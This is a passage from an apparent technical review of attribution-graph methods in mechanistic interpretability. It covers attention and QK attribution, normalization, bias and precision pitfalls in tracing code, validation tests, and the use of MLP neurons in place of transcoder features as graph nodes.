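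### Attention in open tools

In February 2026, the research group OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models, which combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa for the attention layers (OpenMOSS, *Llamascopium* package page). By April, the interpretability website Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs from such models for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

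The graphs show Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle lists the features that contributed most to that head's attention score. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the list includes both pairwise and marginal contributors. In the worked example, pairwise contributors would correspond to single cells of the table and marginal contributors to its row and column totals. The Lorsa dictionary's label, "16k-k64", suggests about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active at each token.

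These QK terms come from software separate from circuit-tracer. Lin and colleagues announced updates to circuit-tracer at the same time, which added support for another kind of transcoder and for loading local features, but did not add QK terms. The terms also appear in a side panel rather than among the graph's edges, so a reader has to connect them to the graph by hand.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for query and key features without any training, by comparing statistics of the queries and keys. This avoids the compute needed to train an autoencoder, and the results don't depend on the quality of an autoencoder's features.

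### Training the model to attend less

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* changes the language model itself. In ordinary attention, the softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so every head contributes at least a little to almost every edge between positions. The method adds a gate for each pair of positions. Each gate opens with a probability that depends on the query and key. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target.

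| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, met to within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |

A sequence of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible connections per head, so 0.22% is about five. For 512 tokens, 0.44% is nearly 600, or slightly more than one per token. Task-specific circuits also shrank, with up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. When the researchers traced cross-layer transcoder features through the sparse models, fewer heads contributed to each edge, which made the responsible heads easier to identify.

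Having fewer heads also leaves fewer QK circuits to examine, but the sparse model differs from the original. Its nearly unchanged loss shows that it predicts text about as well as before, though it may do so differently, because the method encourages the model to find simpler ways of moving information. Graphs that faithfully explain the sparse model could therefore be misleading about the original.

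## Normalization, biases, precision and other choices that change the graph

Two programs can trace the same prompt with the same transcoders and return different edges. Some differences come from bugs, and others from reasonable choices about what to treat as a constant. The details depend on the language model, because current open models apply normalization in different places.

| | Llama 3.2 | Qwen-3 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
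|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before attention and MLP | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Normalization of attention and MLP outputs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization of queries and keys | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soft-capping of attention scores and logits | No | No | Yes | No |

The circuit-tracer library supports models from all four families. Hanna and Ameisen describe freezing the denominators of any layer normalization, which in Gemma should include those on attention and MLP outputs. But they traced Qwen-3, which doesn't normalize those outputs. The package page from Hanna and colleagues doesn't specify how the library handles output normalizations or soft-capping, so anyone tracing Gemma should check the edges numerically. Another check is to trace the same prompt with EleutherAI's *attribute*, if it supports the model. Hanna and colleagues mention it as a separate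 open-source implementation.

### Centring and learned scales

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input, which RMSNorm doesn't do. Suppose the input to a LayerNorm is the sum of two source vectors, $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$. The total is $(3, 5)$, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the output is $(-1, 1)$. A target with encoder vector $(1, 3)$ and no bias then has a preactivation of 2.

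| Treatment of the mean | Edge from (2, 0) | Edge from (1, 5) | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each source's own mean | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Freeze the mean at 4 | 2 | 16 | −16 | 2 |

Each row adds up to the correct preactivation, but the first edge has opposite signs in the two rows. Recomputing the mean, as Mazur and colleagues do, is better than freezing it, because freezing ignores how each source shifts the mean. A simple test is to add the same number to every entry of a source vector. In a LayerNorm model, this should leave that source's edges unchanged.

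After dividing, both kinds of normalization multiply each entry by a learned scale. Some software folds these scales into the next weight matrix to simplify the model. If the transcoder was trained on scaled inputs, the program may then apply the scale twice or not at all. Suppose the vector after division is $(1, 1)$, the scale is $(2, 1)$, and the encoder vector is $(1, 3)$. The correct contribution is 5, but it becomes 4 without the scale and 7 with the scale applied twice. Gemma's code stores each scale minus one, so a program that uses the stored values directly will also get the wrong contribution.

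With the wrong scale, the transcoder reconstructs the MLP's output badly. The local replacement model may still match the original model perfectly, because the error nodes add back the difference. An unusually large reconstruction error is the sign that the scale is wrong.

### Normalization after the MLP

In Gemma, the MLP's output passes through another normalization before it reaches the residual stream. If a transcoder is trained to predict the output before this normalization, both its decoder vectors and its error have to pass through the frozen normalization. If it is trained to predict the normalized output, neither should.

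For example, suppose an MLP output has a size of 10 in some direction, the features reconstruct 8 of it, leaving an error of 2, and the normalization divides by 4. The stream should receive 2 from the features and 0.5 from the error, or 2.5 in total. A program that adds the error after the division gives the stream 4 instead. Comparing the reconstructed stream with the original at each layer shows where this mistake starts.

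The image generators that Mazur and colleagues studied have a similar step, in which a gate multiplies each entry of the MLP's output. They apply the gate to features, errors and decoder biases, but not to input embeddings, which enter the stream without passing through the gate. One of the models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, also has an extra attention step for image tokens in its first 13 blocks. The researchers freeze this step in the same way, with its own gate.

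Normalizing queries and keys has no effect on ordinary edges, because it changes only the attention pattern, which is frozen. It does affect QK attribution, because the terms of an attention score sum to the score only if the program also freezes the normalization denominators for the queries and keys.

### Soft-capped logits

Gemma 2 limits its logits to between −30 and 30 by applying one more nonlinear function after the unembedding:

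$$z' = 30 \tanh(z/30).$$

The edges into a logit decompose the uncapped logit $z$, but the model computes its probabilities from the capped logit $z'$. If two tokens have uncapped logits of 25 and 20, their capped logits are about 20.5 and 17.5, so the log odds between them are 3.0 instead of 5.

Soft-capping also undermines the argument for mean-centred logits. Raising both uncapped logits by 5 shrinks the difference between the capped logits from 3.0 to 2.4, so a shift shared by every token can change the output probabilities.

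A researcher can attribute to the uncapped logit, which keeps the decomposition exact, or multiply its edges by the slope of the cap, which is 0.53 for the first token and 0.66 for the second. Multiplying by the slope doesn't change any source's share of a single logit's input, but it does change attributions to the difference between two logits, and it is accurate only for small changes. If the uncentred edges and biases add up to 25 while the model's output logit is 20.5, the program is decomposing the uncapped value.

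The final normalization needs freezing in any of these models. Leaving it out multiplies all the edges into the logits by the same factor.

### Biases

The edges add up to a target's preactivation only after adding a constant, and that constant can come from many places. Mazur and colleagues include:

- the target's encoder bias
- shifts added after normalization, once they have passed through the encoder
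- the biases of the attention layers' value and output matrices, along with any shifts in front of them
- the decoder biases of earlier transcoders
- the small rounding correction for each attention layer.

The attention layer just before the target is easy to miss. It writes to the residual stream after the last layer boundary where their program records a gradient, so its constants need a separate term. For a target in the first layer, it is the only attention layer that contributes.

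Llama, Qwen-3 and Gemma have no biases in their attention layers and no shifts in their normalizations. Code that works on them can therefore fail on GPT-2, which has both.

The total constant equals the target's preactivation when all the embeddings, feature activations and errors in the frozen model are set to zero, so it can be found without deriving each term. In the earlier two-position example, this gives feature T's bias of −1.

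Decoder biases can also go into the error nodes. The two conventions are mathematically equivalent, but Mazur and colleagues keep the biases separate so that the error nodes contain only what the transcoder failed to capture. If a decoder bias contributes 2 to a target and the error contributes −1.5, the error edge is −1.5 under their convention and 0.5 under the other. Both conventions pass the sum test. However, influence and replacement scores depend on the absolute size of error edges, so they differ between conventions and are comparable across programs only when the programs use the same one.

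### The first token

In many transformers, the residual stream vector at the first position is much larger than those at other positions, and attention heads often attend there when they have no useful information to move. Transcoders can reconstruct this vector poorly, so a program may discard the features at that position.

Discarding the features doesn't change the sum if the error node includes the whole MLP output. If the program also discards the error, the graph loses everything that attention heads carry from those outputs. The shortfall will be largest for targets whose heads attend strongly to the first position.

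Tokenization can cause a related difference, because some programs insert a special marker at the start of the text and others don't. Without the marker, the prompt's first word occupies the unusual first position, and its features may look quite different. Comparing the two programs' token lists shows this immediately.

### Skip connections

Some transcoders include a linear skip connection, a matrix that maps the MLP's input straight to its output alongside the sparse features:

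$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

The skip term belongs to no feature, so a program has to decide where its contribution goes. One option is to let the backward pass go through $W_{\text{skip}}$, which makes it an additional route between earlier sources and later targets. The program can replace the MLP output with

$$W_{\text{skip}}\,x + \text{stop}\!\left(y - W_{\text{skip}}\,x\right),$$

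where "stop" marks a stop-gradient. This expression always equals the true output $y$, but its gradient comes only from the skip connection.

Hanna and colleagues describe stopping gradients at earlier MLP outputs, while Hanna and Ameisen describe stopping them at feature activations. For an ordinary transcoder, the two give the same edges. If the transcoder has a skip connection, stopping the gradient at the whole MLP output also blocks the path through the skip. No node then represents the skip term, so the edges no longer add up to the target feature's full input.

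Putting the skip term in the error node would restore the sum but make the transcoder look less complete. Letting the gradient through instead means that "direct" edges include a linear approximation of the MLP, even though the original model has no such connection.

### TopK transcoders

With a TopK transcoder, the program keeps the connections linear by treating the $k$ features selected at each position as fixed. Each selected feature's activation then equals its preactivation, and the usual edge formula applies.

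This assumption leaves out the competition between features. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features have preactivations of 5, 4 and 3.9. If a source contributes 0.3 to the second feature, removing it lowers that feature to 3.7. The third feature then takes its place with an activation of 3.9, even if the source had no connection to it. The gap between the last selected feature and the first rejected one, here 0.1, indicates how fragile the selection is.

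TopK implementations can also differ when fewer than $k$ preactivations are positive. Plain TopK then keeps some negative values, while other implementations remove them by applying a ReLU afterwards. If a program creates nodes only for activations above zero, the contributions of any negative activations would have no node.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* uses TopK transcoders that keep 1,024 features. Neuronpedia reports that circuit-tracer now supports TopK transcoders, including ones that Zhao and colleagues at Meta trained.

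### Combining positions

Giving a feature a separate node at every position where it is active is especially inconvenient for images. Mazur and colleagues merge these nodes after tracing by summing their edges, which typically reduces the graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to about 900. The total stays the same, but positive and negative contributions from different positions can cancel. Merging nodes before the search would be riskier, because a source whose contributions cancelled might never enter the graph.

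*Metonymic Circuits* averages activations across image patches, and averaging activations and weights before multiplying them can reverse an edge's sign. Suppose a source has activations of 1 and 3 on two patches, with per-unit weights of 2 and −1. Its edges are 2 and −3, which average −0.5. Multiplying the average activation by the average weight instead gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

### Numerical precision

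Researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The number 299 rounds to 300, so 300 − 299 gives zero. Rounding therefore causes the largest relative errors when contributions nearly cancel.

Graphics processors usually do the additions inside a matrix product in 32-bit arithmetic and round the result afterwards. This reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them, because the model still rounds the residual stream at every layer. The order of addition also affects the result. Mazur and colleagues need their rounding correction for attention because the model's optimized attention code adds the numbers in a different order.

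Rounding can also change which features are active. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5 and a preactivation of 0.501. In bfloat16, 0.501 rounds to 0.5, so the feature's activation falls from 0.501 to zero. The error node absorbs the missing output, and the sum test passes either way. The only visible difference is that part of the explanation has moved from a labelled feature to an error node.

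A researcher can find such cases by tracing the prompt in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and comparing the lists of active features. Circuit-tracer has a setting for precision and uses the model's own format by default. Mazur and colleagues run the image generator in bfloat16 but its transcoders in 32-bit arithmetic. Activations and errors should always come from the same run, since mixing runs breaks the exact reconstruction.

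### Misplaced stop-gradients

Suppose feature A has an activation of 2 and contributes 1 to feature C directly. It also contributes 3 to feature B, which has an activation of 3 and contributes 3 to C. With no biases, C has a preactivation of $1 + 3 = 4$.

If the program doesn't stop the gradient at B's activation, the backward pass from C continues through B to A. A's edge into C becomes 4 because it includes the effect through B. B still has its own edge of 3, so the edges add up to 7, which counts the path through B twice.

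A stop-gradient in the wrong place can also lose a path. In the two-position example, feature T received −2.25 through residual connections and 7.875 through attention. If the program stopped the gradient at the attention head's whole output instead of only its pattern, the attention contribution would disappear, and the edges and bias would add up to −3.25 instead of 4.625.

| Mistake | Typical symptom |
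|---|---|
| Feature activations stay connected | Earlier sources also receive credit for effects through later features |
| Attention outputs are disconnected | Every edge between different positions is zero |
| The denominator before the target stays connected | The edges add up to almost zero |
| Attention patterns stay connected | The sum is wrong by an amount that varies with the prompt |

### Three tests

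An implementation should pass three numerical tests before anyone interprets its graphs.

1. **Sum:** The incoming edges plus the constant must equal the target's preactivation. This should hold for targets at several layers and positions, before any pruning.
2. **Reproduction:** The local replacement model must give the same logits as the original model.
3. **Perturbation:** When one source changes and everything else stays frozen, the target must move by the amount its edge predicts.

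Mazur and colleagues use two versions of the local replacement model. For tracing, they save time by returning the stored MLP outputs without running the transcoders. That version would reproduce the original logits, and so pass the reproduction test, even if every error vector were wrong. They therefore validate with the other version, which runs the transcoders and adds the errors.

The perturbation test can use a large change because the frozen model is linear. Doubling a source's activation works as well as raising it by 1%, and the larger effect is easier to distinguish from rounding error. The code for this test is best written separately from the gradient code, because a shared mistake could make their results agree.

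Even so, programs that pass all three tests can produce different graphs. For example, a program can pass with either convention for decoder biases, and the tests don't determine which features near their thresholds should be active.

### Measured discrepancies

In a correct implementation, the sum of a feature's incoming edges can match its preactivation almost exactly. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* describes a toy cross-layer transcoder with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. In 64-bit arithmetic, the largest difference between a preactivation and the sum of its edges was about $10^{-15}$.

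The discrepancies that Mazur and colleagues measured in their 86 graphs were much larger:

| Error in the sum, as a share of the preactivation without biases | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| Median before pruning | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Largest before pruning | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Median after pruning | 10.9% | 8.3% |

Most of the error before pruning arose because the program discarded the many contributions smaller than 0.001 to keep the graphs manageable. When the researchers traced four targets again with the image generator in 32-bit arithmetic, the error changed by at most 0.35 percentage points, so 16-bit rounding had little effect. The largest percentage errors are partly due to targets with small totals, for which the same absolute error is a larger percentage.

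An error of several percent could hide a bug, such as a missing bias equal to 3% of the preactivation. Running a few targets without the cutoff would be a stricter test, since only rounding error should remain. The error after pruning is also an unreliable guide to quality, because it sometimes fell when the researchers removed more edges whose contributions happened to offset those already missing.

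Mazur and colleagues ran the reproduction test on 512 prompts. FLUX.1[schnell] makes an image in four steps, and they substituted the local replacement model at one step at a time. They then compared the final images in the model's internal format.

| Step replaced | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9854 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.9982 | 0.0031 |
| Third | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
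| Fourth | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |

They attribute these differences to rounding, which the original model can amplify in the remaining steps. The fourth step is the cleanest test because no steps follow it. When they replaced the first step in two other image generators, the similarity was 0.9943 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.9602 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Repeating the first-step test in 32-bit arithmetic would test whether rounding explains the whole difference.

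*One Nonlinearity Left* also shows why the perturbation test has to keep other features frozen. It suppressed one feature in the toy network and compared the predicted changes in later preactivations with the actual ones. The features could switch on and off, and the normalization denominators were either live or frozen.

| Layers after the suppressed feature | Normalized squared error, live denominators | Normalized squared error, frozen denominators |
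|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.772 | 0.736 |

One layer later, no other feature could have responded yet, and the prediction was exact with frozen denominators. From the second layer on, the error was large even with frozen denominators. The post attributes this error to features crossing their thresholds, as about 20 of the 96 in each layer did. Someone who ran the perturbation test this way could mistake the effect of the thresholds for a bug in the edges.

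In the toy network, thresholds contributed far more to the error in size after a perturbation than frozen denominators, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect of causing much of it. But the toy network has no MLPs for its transcoder to imitate, so we can't use it to measure how much of the error in a real model comes from differences between the transcoder and the MLPs.

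## Linear attribution with MLP neurons instead of transcoder features

Transcoders take a lot of computation to train, and whatever they fail to reconstruct ends up in error nodes. Researchers can avoid both problems by using the MLP's own neurons as nodes. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the MLP's output, as a transcoder feature does, and the neurons' contributions add up exactly to that output.

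The difficulty with using neurons is in attributing their activations to their inputs. A transcoder feature's preactivation is a single dot product with the residual stream, so it splits into a sum of contributions from earlier sources. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the residual stream, and there is more than one way to divide their product among the earlier sources.

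### Splitting a gated neuron

These models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x.$$

Here $x$ is the normalized stream and $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function, such as SiLU in the Llama models. The activation can be negative because $u$ can be.

The usual way to split it comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass a score backward through a network. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects the rules that apply to transformers. Two of these rules freeze attention patterns and normalization denominators, as in a transcoder graph, and gated neurons require two more.

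The identity rule replaces the activation function by its output-to-input ratio on the prompt, $s = \sigma(g)/g$, and freezes that ratio. For SiLU, $s = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. In an older MLP without gates, this rule is enough, because the activation becomes a constant times one dot product. A gated neuron becomes

$$a = s\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x),$$

which is still a product. Multiplying its gradient by the input counts the product once for each factor:

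$$x \cdot \nabla a = s\,(u\,g + g\,u) = 2a.$$

The half rule therefore divides the gradient by two. If a source adds a vector $v$ to the normalized stream, its contribution to the neuron is

$$A_v = \frac{s}{2}\Big[u\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot v) + g\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot v)\Big] = \frac{a}{2}\left[\frac{w_{\text{gate}} \cdot v}{g} + \frac{w_{\text{up}} \cdot v}{u}\right].$$

The last form is the easiest to interpret. It attributes half of the activation to the sources of $g$ and half to the sources of $u$, in proportion to what each source supplied. The contributions of all sources add up to $a$ if there are no biases.

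*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the gated MLP and points out that, without the half rule, attribution doubles each time a path passes through a gated MLP. Attribution along a path through five gated MLPs would be multiplied by 32.

### One neuron with numbers

Suppose three sources give a SiLU neuron $g = 2$ and $u = 3$. Source A adds 3 to $g$, source B adds 4 to $u$, and source C subtracts 1 from each. The ratio $s$ is 0.881, so the activation is $0.881 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.28$.

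| Source | Plain gradient × input | Gate $\sigma(g)$ frozen | Identity rule only | Identity and half rules | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.82 | 0 | 7.93 | 3.96 | 6.09 |
| B | 7.05 | 7.05 | 7.05 | 3.52 | 7.05 |
| C | −5.03 | −1.76 | −4.40 | −2.20 | −6.15 |
| Sum (rounded) | 11.83 | 5.28 | 10.57 | 5.28 | 6.99 |

Freezing the gate and the half rule both give contributions that sum to the activation. Freezing the gate treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant, so it gives no credit to A, even though A opened the gate and removing A would make the activation slightly negative. The half rule credits A and B about equally, which seems reasonable because the neuron needs both.

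The half rule works only with the identity rule. Halving the plain gradient would give a sum of 5.91, because SiLU's slope at 2 differs from its output-to-input ratio.

None of these methods correctly predicts the effect of every removal. The half rule underestimates all three effects here, because removing either factor of a product removes the whole product. The plain gradient is correct for very small changes. If A's contribution grew by 1%, the activation would rise by about 0.098, whereas the half rule gives 0.040.

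Requiring the attributions to sum to the activation doesn't single out an equal split either. Giving 30% of the credit to the gate and 70% to the other factor would also meet this requirement, as does freezing the gate, which gives it 0% and the other factor 100%. One argument for equal shares is symmetry. Another is that, with $s$ fixed, averaging the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual input gives exactly half the gradient at that input.

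The same researchers treat attention differently, by freezing the attention pattern. An attention head's output is also a product of two input-dependent terms, the attention weight and the vector it scales, but freezing the pattern attributes the output entirely to the vector. Neuron graphs built this way therefore miss query-key effects, as transcoder graphs do.

### From neurons to a graph

To make an edge, Arora and colleagues multiply the source neuron's activation by the derivative of the target neuron's activation under these rules. Stop-gradients on the MLPs in between restrict the edge to direct effects. They then convert the edge into logits:

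$$F_{s \to t} = \frac{A_{s \to t}}{a_t}\,R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the target's total contribution to the output. If a source supplies 2 of a neuron's activation of 5, and the neuron contributes 3 logits, the flow along the edge is 1.2 logits. Dividing by $a_t$ also corrects the sign when the target's activation is negative. Like shares of a signed total, flows become very large when opposing inputs nearly cancel.

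Neuron edges also lack the fixed weight that links two transcoder features. A neuron reads the stream with the vector $\tfrac{s}{2}(u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}})$, so the vector's direction changes with the prompt. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when the neuron is strongly active, this vector points roughly along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is negative. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

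### How well the rules predict real interventions

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the rules to improve attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the difference between the two activations by the coefficient from the rules instead of the gradient. Like attribution patching, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

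They compared both estimates with the effects measured by activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to identify who received an object. The table gives each estimate's Pearson correlation with the measured effects for four of their eight models.

| Model | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
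| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP did better in every comparison but one, the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where it scored 0.962 against 0.979. A more worrying result is that RelP's estimates were much less accurate for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, than for any of the others.

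These results support only some of the rules. The researchers didn't freeze attention patterns, and only three of the eight models have gated MLPs, so most of the evidence doesn't involve the half rule. They also scored whole components, not single neurons. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so a method that halved every effect could still score 1.

For linear layers, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the simplest relevance propagation rule, which equals gradient × input, rather than the variant that reduces noise or the one that gives more weight to positive contributions. They acknowledge that having to choose rules for each model is a drawback of the method.

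Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a public benchmark for locating circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. They describe RelP as the best method on this benchmark, but its average score of 0.08 equals that of ordinary gradient-based edge patching. RelP's advantage may therefore depend on the task and the size of the units.

### About a hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Neurons had seemed to be poor units for describing circuits. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it.

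Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier work treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, but the final matrix has already mixed the activations by that point. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix, where the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". They scored nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the circuits on 40 others. For each circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with its average and measured the logit difference $m$ between the correct and incorrect verb:

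$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}.$$

A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. A second test sets the circuit's neurons to their average activations and leaves the rest unchanged, and the score should then be close to 0. Both tests run on the original model, so they check the chosen neurons independently of the frozen rules.

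The baselines were MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and public sparse autoencoders for all three. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than those of autoencoder features. Using RelP instead removed this difference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The model has 458,752 neurons, and each counts separately at every token position.

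The number of edges was harder to reduce. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers reached over 80% faithfulness with about a tenth of the possible edges. Computing direct effects worked better than letting effects pass through intermediate MLPs.

The study shows that neurons can match autoencoder features on this task, but it didn't test the transcoder features used in most attribution graphs. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple behavior with one obvious variable, whether the subject is singular or plural. Results were similar on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the finding is less likely to be specific to Llama, but those experiments used the same task.

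### Steering the steps from Dallas to Austin

The second experiment was closer to ordinary circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoder features to study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of the same form. They computed each neuron's attribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

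For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", usually in the expected way. For instance, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state. The researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, so the results show that the neurons can change the answer, but they don't show how much the neurons normally contribute to it.

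A test of a single neuron across the whole dataset is more convincing. The neuron's description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most questions.

Selecting 23 of 257 neurons by hand allows wishful thinking, and two later papers automate the work. *ADAG* groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and affect the same outputs. Setting its "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the descriptions of a graph's nodes to a language model and asked it to group them. The model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 capitals prompts.

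*ADAG* also reports results for a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%. It also raised the rate of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so some of the increase in harmful advice may reflect general damage to the model.

### Neurons and transcoders at the same sparsity

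Shabalin and Piotrowski directly compare neurons with transcoder features. To make the two comparable, they keep only the most strongly active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128 per token.

The measure closest to the purpose of an attribution graph is the replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to prompt tokens rather than to errors. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders still scored higher than neurons. The TopK transcoders the researchers tested did not, so the advantage depends on how well the transcoder was trained.

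Keeping only the top neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave very poor results, so the researchers trained a linear map to correct those neurons' output. With this correction, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison with transcoders favors the neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly on the model's predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs. Training the map also gives up the neurons' advantage of needing no training.

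A third comparison measures how closely the replacement's response to small input changes matches the MLP's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the matrix of a transcoder's derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Features that closely match single neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. In late layers, the top neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder.

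Those other features are the main reason to train a transcoder, so it matters whether they reflect anything in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that they do, partly because such features often fail to reappear when they retrain a transcoder from a different random start. Their own results are mixed. With one JumpReLU transcoder, about 67,000 features reappeared but only 13,000 matched neurons, so most of the stable features didn't correspond to single neurons. The researchers don't explain what those features are.

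### What replaces the error nodes

A neuron graph avoids reconstruction error only if it includes every neuron. On a 20-token prompt, Llama 3.1 8B has about 9 million neuron nodes, so a reader has to discard nearly all of them to make the graph readable. A thousand neurons that each contribute 0.1% of the output would all fall below the 0.5% threshold, though together they could account for all of it.

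Discarded neurons are still an improvement on error nodes, whose causes are unavailable. A discarded neuron has a known activation and known inputs, so a researcher can restore it and trace its causes. With neurons, researchers can also trace a model on the day of its release, or at many points during training, without fitting a new dictionary each time.

Neurons are harder to interpret than transcoder features except when strongly active, and a graph for a particular prompt may depend on moderate activations. In an example from Shabalin and Piotrowski, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". The neuron graph contains three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Transcoder features combine two to four neurons each, and some of these features respond specifically to red.

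For a model without a good transcoder, neurons are the obvious starting point, and a new transcoder should have to give better results than they do. If a good transcoder is available, it is worth tracing the prompt with both neurons and transcoder features, especially if the explanation depends on a narrow concept or on early layers, where few transcoder features match neurons. Differences between the two graphs need careful interpretation because their edges are computed differently. A transcoder edge is a term in a sum of dot products, while a neuron edge also depends on the decision to split each product equally.
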